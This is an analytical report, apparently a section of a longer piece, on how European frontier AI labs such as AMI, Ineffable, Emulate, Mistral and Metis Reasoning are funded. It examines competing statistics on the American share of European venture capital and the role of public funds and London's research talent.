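AMI is the closest match to Ineffable. Yann LeCun, like Silver, doubts that language models are the way forward, and his company builds world models instead. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its value at $3.5 billion before the new money, when it was less than three months old. The $1.03 billion round brought that to about $4.5 billion, the post-money figure in Sacra's *AMI Labs*. These figures imply that the investors bought about 22.7% of AMI, compared with 21.6% of Ineffable by the same calculation.

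AMI's round differs in who led it, with three European co-leads and two American ones. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* lists all five, including the firm's own venture arm, Cathay Innovation, which The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* describes as French. The other European leads are HV Capital, which is German, and Hiro Capital, which is based in London. The American leads are Greycroft, a New York venture firm, and Bezos Expeditions, which invests the fortune of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

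Cathay had already backed AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, from the early days of his previous company, the French start-up Nabla. Flying Fish invested in Ineffable through a similar connection, but Cathay, unlike Flying Fish, is European.

French institutions also invested, whereas few British ones invested in Ineffable. Sacra lists the state investment bank Bpifrance, the advertising group Publicis, and the investment vehicles of the Dassault and Mulliez families. Asian investors were prominent too, including Samsung, Toyota's venture arm and Singapore's state investment company, Temasek. Nvidia invested, as it did in Ineffable.

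Most of AMI's money may still have come from outside Europe. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that has studied who funds European AI start-ups, cites estimates that a lead investor may supply 20% to 50% of a round. AMI's round had five leads and other investors as well, so the leads must have supplied less than 20% each on average. If the two American leads invested much more than the three European ones, the round could have been mostly American.

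### Emulate and Recursive

Three members of DeepMind's world-model team founded Emulate in August 2026. By 17 September it was in advanced talks on its seed round, according to Dina's summary of reports by the Financial Times and Bloomberg. Both outlets named Index Ventures and Lightspeed as the leads, with the Swedish firm Creandum also taking part. The terms were not final.

The Financial Times gave a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg gave $3 billion. The difference equals the $700 million that Emulate hoped to raise, so they may have been describing the same price, with one including the new money. In that case, the investors would get about 19% of the company (0.7 ÷ 3.7).

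If Index counts as American, Emulate's round had two American leads, as Ineffable's did. However, PitchBook classifies several of Index's growth funds as British in its list of Europe's largest venture funds (Rajan and Allaway, 2026, *Q1 2026 European Venture Report*), which would give Emulate one American and one British lead.

Recursive Superintelligence, the lab of the former DeepMind researcher Tim Rocktäschel, is harder to use in this comparison because it may not be European. SeedBlink's *State of fundraising in Q2 2026* (2026) calls it a London company and lists its round among the quarter's biggest Series A and B rounds in Europe. But the same sentence also places QuantWare, a Dutch maker of quantum processors, in London, which makes it weak evidence of where Recursive is based. If the lab is run from California with some staff in London, its round would not show how European labs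 raise money, so it is safer to leave it out.

Two companies that compete with frontier labs for investors, but are not frontier labs themselves, raised large rounds in March 2026. NEURA Robotics, a German robot maker, raised €1.5 billion at a post-money valuation of €5 billion. According to Rajan and Allaway, the round was led by Amazon, the cryptocurrency company Tether and the venture arm of the chip designer Qualcomm, none of which is European. Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI for lawyers, raised €467 million. Dealroom and Prosus quote the founder Seb Johnson, who complained that Legora had only one European venture firm among its shareholders and asked, "Are European VCs asleep at the wheel?"

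### How the same rounds give different percentages

Beyond single deals, there are several statistics on how much of European start-up funding is American. They range from about a fifth to about three quarters, largely because they count different things. Suppose that four European start-ups raise $200 million between them:

| Round | Size | Lead investor | American money in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
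| A | $100 million | American | $40 million |
| B | $60 million | European | $5 million |
| C | $20 million | European | None |
| D | $20 million | European | None |

American investors took part in two of the four rounds (50%). Those two rounds raised $160 million, or 80% of the total value. American investors led only Round A, which accounted for 25% of the deals and 50% of the value. They supplied $45 million, or 22.5% of the money.

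All of these percentages are correct. The 80% is much higher than the 22.5% because it includes all $60 million of Round B, although Americans invested only $5 million of it. Foreign investors tend to join larger rounds, which raises any percentage based on the total size of the rounds they join.

Because a round can have several leads, the American share also depends on whether one counts investors or rounds. Ineffable and AMI had seven lead investors between them, of which four (57%) were American, but both rounds had at least one American lead.

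The choice makes a large difference to this year's figures for Europe. Ineffable's round, which Americans led alone, was 39% of the seed money that Tech.eu counted for European AI companies, and AMI's, which had an American co-lead, was another 37%. The American-led share is therefore at least 39% if an analyst counts only rounds with exclusively American leads, and at least 76% if any American co-lead is enough.

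Of these measures, the share of the money is the most useful for judging whether Europe depends on American capital, but it is also the hardest to obtain because investors rarely disclose how much they put in. The AI Now Institute instead divided each round equally among its investors, and acknowledged that this probably understates the lead investors' contributions. These estimates can be far off. Dividing Ineffable's round equally among its thirteen institutions would assign about $85 million to each, including the British Business Bank, which invested $20 million.

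### The 73% of lead investors

The most widely repeated figure is that 73% of the lead investors in European AI companies are American by the later growth stages. Pärson used it in Fortune (2026), and Lazarus used it four weeks later, in May 2026, in almost the same words. Neither cited a source alongside it.

The 73% figure almost certainly comes from Dealroom and Prosus. Their March report has a chart of the lead investors in European AI rounds above $100 million, by origin, from 2020 to early 2026, and the chart includes that number. IT-Online wrote in its news item on the report that almost three quarters of the investors backing Europe's "breakout" AI companies are American, which supports reading the 73% as the American share.

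The chart has three other percentages, 76% and two of 54%, none of which can be part of the same whole as the 73%. The page also carries the note "To be finished!", and the note remains in the chapter that Prosus published separately. Journalists and investors have therefore been repeating a number from a page that its makers apparently never finished. The Decoder also pointed out that Prosus, as one of Europe's largest technology investors, has a stake in the report's conclusions.

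The 73% figure, if correct, is a share of lead investors rather than of money, so it is comparable to the count of seven leads above. A lead that supplied a fifth of a round counts as much as one that supplied half. IT-Online's version refers to investors in general, which loses this distinction. The chart also calls these rounds "late-stage" but appears to define them by size, in which case a company's first sale of shares could qualify, as AMI's and Ineffable's did.

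Dealroom's figures for money are lower. According to the report's summary, more than half of the late-stage capital for European AI start-ups comes from abroad, mostly from the United States. A chart of where European companies' venture capital came from in 2024 and 2025 shows 17%, 35% and 58%, which are most plausibly the overseas shares at the early, middle and late stages. An older study by the investment group Roosh with Dealroom, reported in Fortune (2024), put the American share at 40% to 50% of the money in European AI rounds of $40 million or more.

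American investors therefore seem to lead a larger share of the big rounds than the share of the money they provide. This would happen if American firms set the price and Europeans then joined on those terms, as EQT Ventures and the British state did at Ineffable.

The European Commission found that the participation of EU investors falls to 26% in AI deals above €25 million. The remaining 74% includes British investors, who count as European here, and Swiss and Asian investors, as well as American ones. Hiro Capital, one of AMI's European leads, would be outside the EU figure if the Commission classifies it by its London base.

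### PitchBook's 70%

In November, Krudy reported PitchBook data showing that European start-ups had raised $58.7 billion of venture capital so far in 2026, with American firms "providing 70 percent of the total". That 70 percent, about $41 billion, is more likely the total value of the rounds American investors joined than the amount they supplied themselves.

The main reason is how PitchBook counts other kinds of investor. Rajan and Allaway report that companies investing through their venture arms were "involved in" €13 billion of European deals in the first quarter of 2026, or 59.2% of total value. They count the full value of any round that included at least one such investor.

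Counting a whole round as corporate-backed because one corporate investor took part can greatly inflate a figure. Cloover, a German clean-energy finance company, raised €1,044.5 million, of which only €22 million came from selling shares and the rest was debt. Bosch's venture arm took part, so the full amount is counted among deals with corporate investors. Unless Bosch was also a lender, it contributed at most about 2% of the total.

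PitchBook also usually reports American "participation" in European deals. Navina Rajan, one of the report's two authors, said that American venture firms took part in 19% of European deals in 2023 and that the share had been rising since, according to *The European startup market's data doesn't match its energy*. PitchBook's *2026 EMEA Private Capital Outlook* uses the same measure for private equity, which mostly buys established companies, and predicts that Americans will take part in 25% of European deals.

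Americans can take part in only around 20% of European deals while those deals make up 70% of total value, because so much of the money goes to a few companies. In the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data in SeedBlink, rounds of €100 million or more were only 1.8% of European deals but 55.4% of their value. The measure by value counts the whole of any round Americans join, so they would have reached 55.4% by putting any sum into each of those rounds and joining no others. Joining some of the middle-sized rounds as well would be enough to reach 70%.

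American companies also invested in the first quarter's largest deals. Nvidia invested in AMI, the data-centre company Nscale and the self-driving company Wayve. Amazon and Qualcomm invested in NEURA, and the software company Salesforce invested in Legora. These five rounds raised €5.8 billion, more than a quarter of the €21.9 billion raised across an estimated 2,800 deals in those three months. Each round would count in full because at least one American company took part.

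Participation by value explains the 70% more easily than a literal reading does. Read literally, the figure would require the American share across all stages to be well above the 58% that Dealroom's chart seems to give for all overseas investors at the late stage alone. That is still possible, because American investment may have grown steeply in 2026, and PitchBook may have better information about individual contributions than it publishes.

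PitchBook counts Israel as part of Europe, and Israeli companies raised €3.1 billion of the €24.8 billion it recorded for European AI in 2025, about an eighth. If Israeli start-ups rely more on American investors than European start-ups do, excluding them would lower the 70% figure. Some of PitchBook's totals, such as Cloover's, also include debt.

According to PitchBook data cited by SeedBlink, about 1,600 American investors took part in European rounds in the first half of 2026, as many as British investors. That is good evidence that Ineffable's backers were part of a broad movement. The count shows little about how much money they invested, since a firm that invested $1 million and one that invested $250 million each count once.

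### Totals that count the start-up's location

Other statistics compare Europe with the United States by adding up what start-ups on each side received, without showing who invested the money. The headline figure in the November 2026 report by the London venture firm Atomico is one of these. It shows that investment in European start-ups has risen to $81 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026). All of Ineffable's $1.1 billion would count towards such a total, including the part from California.

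Atomico's $81 billion is $22 billion more than the PitchBook total that Krudy reported earlier in the month. New deals could hardly explain so large a gap, so the two totals must differ in what they include or in the period they cover. It would therefore be wrong to apply PitchBook's 70% to Atomico's total and conclude that Americans invested $57 billion.

Dealroom and Prosus blur the same distinction. They write that American investors "outspend" Europe three times over at the breakout stage, when a company starts to grow quickly, and nine times at the late stage. Their figures for AI funding in 2025 are as follows:

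| Stage | European start-ups | American start-ups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $3.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 1.4 |
| Breakout | $6.6 billion | $18.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Late | $11.6 billion | $141 billion | 12.2 |

The three European figures add up to $21.8 billion, the same total the report gives elsewhere for investment in European AI start-ups that year. The table therefore compares what companies received, regardless of where the investors were based, so an American investment in a Swedish company counts as European. European investors must have put less than $21.8 billion into European companies, so the report understates its case on this point.

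The report's late-stage ratio also varies. The summary gives nine to one, but its figures of $12 billion and $141 billion work out to about twelve to one, the ratio given beside the chart. Pärson gave six to one for later stages.

The gap is similar across all industries. In late November, Saillofest (2026) reported in *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse* that European start-ups had received a seventh as much as American ones since the start of the year. Crunchbase, another data firm, counted $42 billion for Europe and $392 billion for North America in the first half of 2026, a ratio of more than nine, as SeedBlink reported. These comparisons are good evidence that European companies have less to spend than American ones, but they don't show where the investors behind Europe's $42 billion are based.

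### Seed rounds near a billion dollars

Europe has had too few very large early rounds for percentages to mean much. In March 2026, Dealroom and Prosus listed Europe's ten largest seed rounds. The third largest, after AMI's and the one Ineffable was then planning, was $220 million in May 2024, about a fifth of AMI's. Until this year, no European lab had tested whether local investors would lead a seed round of $500 million or more.

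One deal can also greatly change a whole quarter's statistics. SeedBlink puts European seed funding in the second quarter of 2026 at $3.2 billion, about $1 billion of which went to Ineffable. If Silver had chosen a European investor to lead the round, the share of that quarter's seed money in rounds led only by Americans would have been around 30 percentage points lower.

The individual deals support a narrower conclusion, that Ineffable is typical in having American leads but less typical in having no others. An American firm was among the leads at AMI and Ineffable and in the reported plan for Emulate. AMI is only one counterexample to all-American leads, but it is a strong one, because its round came only weeks before Ineffable's, at nearly the same price, for a company with just as little to show. European firms helped lead that billion-dollar bet on a researcher's reputation, but they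 did so alongside two American investors, and no European lab is known to have raised a seed round of that size without an American lead.

Whether American investors join a round appears to depend more on its size than on the company's age. If Dealroom's 17% is the overseas share of early-stage money, Europeans normally provide most of a start-up's early funding. But a lab that needs a billion dollars at the outset turns to American investors in its seed round, while a company that starts with $2 million may not do so until years later.

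According to Mensch, Americans still held less than 30% of Mistral after several large rounds, so an American-led round at that point does not necessarily result in American ownership.

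## Whether European money can pay for such labs

Mistral is the best test of whether European investors can pay for a frontier lab. It has raised more than AMI or Ineffable, and the main investor in each of its last two rounds was not American. It is also building its own data centres, so its finances show how much money a lab needs once it stops relying on rented computers. European manufacturers, banks and public funds have supplied much of the money. European venture capital firms have taken part, but they led neither round.

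### Koyeb and the Swedish data centre

Mistral's first acquisition, which Semafor reported alongside Silver's planned raise, was Koyeb, a Parisian start-up founded in 2021. Koyeb (2026) announced the agreement on 17 February. It sells a "serverless" cloud platform, which means customers don't have to choose, set up or maintain servers themselves. A developer submits an application, and Koyeb's software finds a machine for it, starts more copies when traffic rises and shuts them down when traffic stops. This is useful for AI because the chips are too expensive to leave idle. The platform also offers sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where an AI agent can run code without affecting anything else.

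Koyeb had only about fifteen people, according to cafetech's *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral*. The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb* reported that the founders and all 13 of their staff joined Mistral's engineers, on undisclosed terms. Koyeb already ran tens of thousands of applications on servers in ten locations, so Mistral was mainly buying working software and the people who understood it.

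Mistral already had the chips for Mistral Compute, its service for renting out computing power. According to Koyeb's announcement, the service is starting with 18,000 Nvidia processors and 40 megawatts of data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity the data centres can draw. Koyeb's software is meant to let many customers share those chips and pay only for what they use.

The purchase was small beside Mistral's plan, announced the same month, to spend €1.2 billion on a data centre in Sweden. The centre should open in 2027 and draw 23 megawatts, which cafetech says will raise Mistral's computing capacity by half. The project works out at about €52 million per megawatt. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Arthur Mensch gave a similar price in May, when he told the French parliamentary inquiry that a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) takes $50 billion of investment over five years.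 He hoped to reach one gigawatt by 2029. By August the target was "up to 1 GW" by 2030, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026).

### Where Mistral's money came from

| Date | Form | Sum | Main source | Valuation with the new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series C | €1.7 billion | ASML (Dutch) | €11.7 billion |
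| March 2026 | Debt | $830 million, about €720 million | Seven banks: five French, one British, one Japanese | Not applicable |
| September 2026 | Series D | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korean), with the Scaleup Europe Fund (European) and PSG Equity (American) as co-leads | Over €21 billion |

These add up to about €5.4 billion in twelve months, and Mistral sold only a small part of itself to raise it. If both rounds were entirely new shares, each sold a little over 14% of the company, and those who owned Mistral before September 2025 would still hold about 73% even if they bought nothing more. Excluding the new €3 billion, Mistral was worth about €18 billion in September 2026, roughly 54% more than a year earlier. That is a smaller rise than the one between the headline valuations.

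*Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that manufacturers led both share sales. ASML, which is also a Mistral customer, makes the machines that print circuits on advanced chips, and Samsung makes memory and other chips. A manufacturer can gain from better technology as well as from a higher share price, so it may accept a deal that a venture fund would find too expensive. Ineffable has no product for manufacturers to use, which makes it harder to raise money from them. But Toyota's venture arm and Samsung both backed AMI, which had no product either.

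The March loan was Mistral's first debt, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). It paid for 13,800 Nvidia chips at a data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Linklaters, which advised the banks, calls it the first "limited recourse" loan for AI chips in Europe. Lenders in such a loan rely on one project's income and equipment for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company. They therefore care less about whether Mistral wins the AI race than whether customers will pay to use those chips. The site brought Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts, and the company wants 200 by the end of 2027. At Mensch's price, the remaining 156 megawatts would cost nearly $8 billion, more than twice the Series D.

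No American bank was among the seven lenders. European banks could evidently finance a lab's computers even though European venture firms were not leading the lab's share sales. That does not help Ineffable yet, because it has no revenue with which to repay a loan. The data centre also still involves an American company. Nvidia makes the chips and owns Mistral shares, and Gide, Mistral's law firm, says the site will be available to Nvidia.

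American investors were prominent in the Series D too. Mistral AI named 23 investors, including the leads. Ten have their main offices in Europe, nine in the United States and one, Samsung, in Asia. The other three, Index Ventures, DST Global and the venture firm Headline, work across continents. The Americans include the asset manager BlackRock and the venture investors Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Salesforce's investment arm. Mistral did not say how much any of the 23 invested.

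The Scaleup Europe Fund, a European public fund, co-led Mistral's €3 billion round, Europe's largest share sale by a technology company, but it probably supplied only a small part of the money. It plans to invest between €30 million and €300 million in each company, according to Zamfir (2026), in *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene*. If it kept to that range, it supplied at most a tenth of the round and received no more than about 1.4% of Mistral.

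Mensch told the inquiry that there were no European venture investors for Mistral to take on, which cannot be literally true, because the French firms Eurazeo and Korelya Capital and the British firm Phoenix Court were all shareholders by September. He more likely meant that no European venture firm could invest on the scale of the American ones. His "less than 30%" figure, given in answer to a question about Americans, covered only venture capital firms, so the total American stake, including companies such as Nvidia, could be higher.

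Money for the largest data centres has come from outside Europe. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a member of the French parliament, told the same hearing that Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX had put 35 billion, presumably euros, into Campus IA, a site planned near Paris that would draw 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts. That is more than six times what Mistral raised in its busiest fundraising year. Mensch said Mistral had a very small stake in Campus IA and would be one of its customers.

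### Selling computing as well as models

In August 2026, Mistral began offering other developers' open models on its computers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) described this as a move from only making models towards supplying infrastructure. Its example was a customer who uses Mistral's models for general tasks and leaves the harder work, complex coding, to GLM-5.2. Olivier Sichel, who runs the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts, praised Mistral Compute as a "European neocloud", meaning a company that rents out AI chips. A critic could say that Mistral raised money to build European AI and is spending it on American chips that run other developers' models.

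Mensch had already answered the general point in May, arguing that cloud computing and AI are a single business. Ordinary cloud services, such as storage, have thin profit margins, so a newcomer without high sales volume cannot grow by starting there. AI is more profitable. He estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs about $10 billion a year to provide and brings in about $20 billion, and the difference can pay for research. He therefore thinks a company should start with AI and add the other services later. Mistral AI added in August that customers already combine several models and want control over where all of them run.

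This explains why a model maker would want data centres, but the reasoning depends on the margin staying near 50%. Mensch admitted that the industry was "not completely" earning what his model requires. Hosting GLM-5.2 also gives Mistral little protection from competitors, because other cloud companies can run the open model too. If they compete on price, the margin could shrink towards the thin ones he wants to avoid.

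Mistral is still developing its own models. Mensch said it was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026, and most of its customers were still running Mistral's models on their own computers or through other cloud providers in August. But its revenue target was also about €1 billion, so research alone would use up all of it. Mistral therefore needs outside money for data centres, and is trying to get some of it from its customers.

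Mistral sells what it calls European Compute Units, which give a company several years' access to its data centres in return for a long-term commitment. Mensch told the inquiry that a developer who knows who will buy its computing can borrow more and build faster. European buyers are often too small to provide that assurance alone. He contrasted Europe's sixty or so telecoms operators with the three in the United States, which each have a far larger budget. Pooling their orders would let European companies finance a lab as customers, without buying its shares. He wants governments to do the same, and estimated that public bodies already accounted for about a fifth of Mistral's software revenue.

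### Why European venture funds seldom lead such rounds

Venture fund managers raise a fixed sum and spread it over many companies because they expect some to fail, so they limit how much they put into any one. The Scaleup Europe Fund's maximum of €300 million per company is 6% of its €5 billion target, and other funds may allow more.

That limit determines how large a fund must be to lead a round. On the AI Now Institute's range for a lead's share, 20% to 50%, a single European lead in Ineffable's €936 million round would have needed between €187 million and €468 million. Dividing those sums by the limit on a single holding gives the size of the fund:

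| Most the fund may put in one company | Fund needed to supply 20% of the round | Fund needed to supply 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of the fund | €3.1 billion | €7.8 billion |
| 10% of the fund | €1.9 billion | €4.7 billion |

Science|Business reports that the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund would be larger than any existing European technology growth fund. So even the biggest European funds would struggle to supply half of a round like Ineffable's, and smaller ones could not supply a fifth. Growing European companies usually have trouble raising money at home once they need close to €100 million, according to Science|Business, and Ineffable raised about nine times that.

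Fund size is only part of the explanation. AMI split the lead role among five investors, and Flying Fish raised a separate fund for its investment in Ineffable. European firms could use both methods, but they can't easily win a negotiation against an American firm that can offer the whole lead investment from a single fund within days.

European investors also put much of their AI money into American companies. S&P Global (2026) found that private equity and venture firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, 83% more than in 2024, and $6.21 billion in American ones. The average deal was about $17 million at home and $31 million in the United States. These figures seem to support Prosus's complaint about savings leaving Europe, but they are probably inflated in the same way as PitchBook's. They appear to include all of Mistral's Series C and the full $750 million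 round raised by the American chip company Groq, in which one German firm took part.

Venture firms need outside investors to raise bigger funds, and in the United States pension funds are an important source of that money. Mensch blamed the lack of pension funds in countries such as France for Mistral's need to look abroad for funding. French pensions come mostly from current workers' contributions, which leaves little to invest.

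The Netherlands has large pension funds, but they have put little into European start-ups by the standards of frontier AI. ABP, the largest, has committed €250 million to the Scaleup Europe Fund and plans to put about €1 billion into European venture capital over three years, according to Didymus (2026), in *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund*. Ineffable's seed round alone would have used up almost all of that three-year budget. Small changes in how pension funds invest could still make a big difference, since funds with €100 billion between them would supply €1 billion by moving 1% of it into venture capital.

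The small size of European venture funds may itself discourage pension funds from investing. A pension fund that wants to invest €250 million at a time would have to supply most of a €300 million venture fund, and few would want to depend so heavily on one manager. Larger funds would be easier for them to invest in, but someone would have to create those funds first.

EU institutions are trying to fund such labs with European money. In September, the European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group launched a voluntary pact to encourage pension funds, banks and insurers to invest in European venture funds. The Brussels Times' *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups* (2026) reported that thirteen institutions had signalled support. The €20 billion would consist of the Scaleup Europe Fund and a €15 billion "fund of funds", which invests in venture funds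 and lets them choose the companies.

The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026) reported that by 9 November, seven EU countries, not including France, were committing about €2 billion to the fund of funds, and fourteen institutions intended to invest more than €8 billion in growing European companies. If the full €10 billion arrived and was split equally among twenty venture funds, each would have another €500 million. With a 10% limit, each could invest another €50 million in one company. Five funds that agreed on a company and a price could then add €250 million, over a quarter of Ineffable's round.

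### The public funds and Ineffable's round

Ineffable's £814 million round was 1.6 times the size of Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. The fund may have less than £500 million to spend on shares. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* mentions a £282 million offer to support research and development at start-ups. If that money comes out of the £500 million, £218 million is left for shares, which would have covered 27% of Ineffable's round.

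The fund also gives each start-up up to a million hours of free processor time on British supercomputers, equivalent to running about 114 processors continuously for a year. Mistral's 13,800 chips near Paris, which are newer than many processors in public supercomputers, could provide as much in three days. The allowance is valuable to a small company testing an idea, but a frontier lab would soon need more. Companies in which the fund buys shares also get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for researchers. These terms suit a young company like Callosum, the fund's first investment, better than one already raising a billion dollars.

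The Scaleup Europe Fund has a target of €5 billion, compared with £500 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. Ineffable's entire round would have taken 19% of the European fund. The EU's budget supplies €1 billion. The other founders include Novo Holdings, which manages the wealth behind the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the German insurer Allianz and the Wallenberg family's Swedish investment group. EQT manages the fund and is adding its own money (EQT, 2026). The fund's maximum investment of €300 million would have covered 32% of Ineffable's round, more than Nvidia reportedly supplied. The fund was therefore large enough to be a lead investor, but other reasons would have prevented it from taking part.

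The simplest explanation is that the Scaleup Europe Fund did not yet exist. The European Commission completed the legal steps on 4 August, more than three months after Ineffable's announcement, according to its *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026).

The fund is also meant for older companies. Science|Business and S&P Global both report that it will invest from Series B onward. The official rules, in the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, don't name a series but refer to companies "in growth and scaleup stages" that need €100 million or more, including later investments. Ineffable easily met the size condition, but a five-month-old company with no product was not at a growth stage in any ordinary sense. The fund's early choices were much more established. Its first investment was Iceye, a Finnish satellite company whose valuation had risen from €2.4 billion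 to more than €10 billion in six months, according to Staunstrup (2026) in *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag*. The fund invested in Mistral a month later.

A Series B from Ineffable would raise a different problem, because the company is British. In June, Sifted (2026) reported that British companies were not eligible. Britain belongs to Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that pays for the Commission's share, but not to the part that invests in companies. A European Innovation Council guide says that temporary rules now let British companies apply, including to the Scaleup Europe Fund, but the fund can invest in them only after an amendment, presumably to the agreement between Britain and the EU. The European Commission's *List of participating countries* (2026), dated 10 July, also mentions these special arrangements.

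That amendment is partly political. The British Business Bank wanted to invest in the fund, a step that needed approval from London and Brussels. In late July, France raised concerns about a proposed British contribution of €150 million, according to Caproasia's *France Raised Concerns UK Government $171 Million (€150 Million) Contribution* (2026). The contribution would be only 3% of the fund's target, so the dispute was probably more about whether a country outside the EU should benefit than about the money.

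Ineffable has one other way to qualify. The fund accepts companies that intend to move to an eligible country, so Silver could apply by promising to relocate to Paris or Amsterdam. The fund would then expect most of the value the company creates, including its intellectual property, to stay in the EU or an associated country. Unless the two sides settle the amendment, Europe's largest public technology fund will give Ineffable a reason to leave Britain, even though the British government invested in the company to keep it there.

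## What London contributes

London's main contribution to Ineffable is people. Investors can easily send money from California, but researchers with homes, families and sometimes university posts are harder to move, so a lab has good reason to open where the people it wants already live. David Silver had a long career at DeepMind in London and is still a professor at University College London (UCL).

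Government help came too late to explain Silver's choice of London. Kahn reported on 30 January 2026 that Ineffable would be based there, and the Sovereign AI Fund did not launch until 16 April. Silver may have known that help was coming. According to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*, ministers had announced plans for a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025, the month Geordie Rose registered the company.

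State help might still affect whether he stays. George Mills, an investment director at the British Business Bank, told UKTN (2026) that the bank was pleased to back important businesses "to scale and stay in the UK".

### The September hires

In September 2026, Kahn reported that Ineffable had hired six people with the title of cofounder. Four came from Google DeepMind.

| Name | Previous employer | Earlier work | Job at Ineffable |
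|---|---|---|---|
| Junhyuk Oh | Google DeepMind | Led reinforcement learning on AlphaStar | Reinforcement learning |
| Wojciech Czarnecki | Google DeepMind | AI agents that compete or cooperate | Science team |
| Lasse Espeholt | Google DeepMind | MetNet, a weather prediction system | Compute, infrastructure and engineering strategy |
| Chris Apps | Google DeepMind | Managed large research projects | "Mission acceleration" |
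| Alexandre Laterre | InstaDeep, a London AI company | Head of research | Research engineering |
| Heather Gorham | Flying Fish | Venture capital partner | Compute, fundraising and operations |

Oh's research is especially close to Ineffable's plan. People normally write the algorithms for reinforcement learning, but in 2025 Oh was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new ones. Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate some of its research.

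Czarnecki worked on agents that learned to play capture the flag in teams in the video game Quake III Arena. That experience is useful to a lab that wants to train agents without human data, because agents can learn from each other instead. As each agent improves, the others face a harder opponent and have something new to learn.

Constantin (2026) argues in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that Silver is rebuilding one team from the years before DeepMind reorganised around Gemini. This fits Apps, Czarnecki and Oh, who worked with him on AlphaStar. It fits the other three less well, since Espeholt built weather models and Laterre and Gorham did not come from DeepMind.

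Other former DeepMind staff have started companies in Britain. Emulate's founders came from DeepMind's world-model team, and senior researchers left to start Cursive, which develops AI agents that keep learning while people use them. Danyal Akarca, a founder of Callosum, came from Cambridge University, but he too cited the talent at British universities and "labs like DeepMind" when he called the UK the natural place for his company. He said this in a UK government press release about the government's investment in Callosum, so he had a reason to praise the UK.

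Kahn describes Ineffable's hires as part of a wave of departures that has made DeepMind look as if it is struggling. A researcher's move from DeepMind to Ineffable leaves the number of researchers in London unchanged. The city gains if DeepMind hires a replacement, or if the researcher can now pursue work that DeepMind had given less priority. Constantin's account of DeepMind's turn towards Gemini makes the second gain plausible.

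American labs are hiring from the same pool. OpenAI has advertised for researchers in London to help train its flagship models, and Elon Musk's xAI has advertised a model-training job there (*Member of Technical Staff*, 2026). They probably wouldn't recruit for such specialised work in a city with few suitable people. But this also means that Ineffable has to compete with much richer employers for staff, and that American companies own a good deal of London's frontier research.

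UCL's contribution is harder to measure. Silver and Thore Graepel, another DeepMind veteran, are both professors there, which presumably helps them spot promising students. However, none of the six September hires came from a UCL post, so DeepMind has been the more important direct source of senior staff.

### Metis Reasoning

Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo, left DeepMind in the summer of 2026. In October he launched Metis Reasoning, which will be based among the AI companies of King's Cross in London, according to *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026).

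Like Silver, Graepel thinks that making language models larger will not remove some of their limits, and he draws on AlphaGo for an alternative. AlphaGo combined neural networks, which suggested promising moves and judged positions, with a search through possible continuations. Ineffable builds on Silver's later work on self-play, while Graepel is more interested in the search. In *Metis Reasoning*, Constantin (2026) explains Metis's argument through Move 37, a famous move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's network put the chance of a human expert playing it at about one in 10,000. The Metis founders argue that AlphaGo found the move by searching and evaluating, which they regard as reasoning, rather than by prediction alone.

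Their proposed system would keep its knowledge separate from its reasoning. It would work roughly as follows:

- Neural networks interpret language and images.
- An explicit record holds what the system knows, how certain each item is and what evidence supports it.
- A separate judgement system admits a new claim to the record only if the evidence is good enough.
- The system chooses its next step by how much that step would reduce its uncertainty.

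People could inspect and correct such a record more easily than knowledge spread across a language model's parameters. But much knowledge is vague or depends on context, and somebody would have to find a way to represent it.

Graepel told Butcher that a prototype can reason about scientific problems at PhD level, but the company has published no independent benchmarks. The scientists who have tried it have links to the founders' biotechnology businesses. Graepel expected a version for outside testing within three to six months.

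Metis counts as a frontier lab because of its ambition. It has only 12 people, but Graepel believes this sort of system could eventually replace all existing AI. Metis also depends less on DeepMind than Ineffable does. Its other three founders are Piers Ingram, a technology and biotechnology entrepreneur, Michael Warren, a robotics expert who worked at Boeing, and David Berman, head of AI at Cambridge Consultants. The company lists offices in London, Singapore and Los Angeles. Butcher understood that Graepel was raising a large round, but did not name any investors.

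### Supercomputers and visas

The British state offers start-ups time on the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers. Under Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, officials judge applicants on their strategic value to Britain, their growth plans, the quality of their research and how much they need the computing power. The maximum award is a million processor hours, equal to just under eight days' use of all 5,400 Nvidia chips in Bristol's Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful computer.

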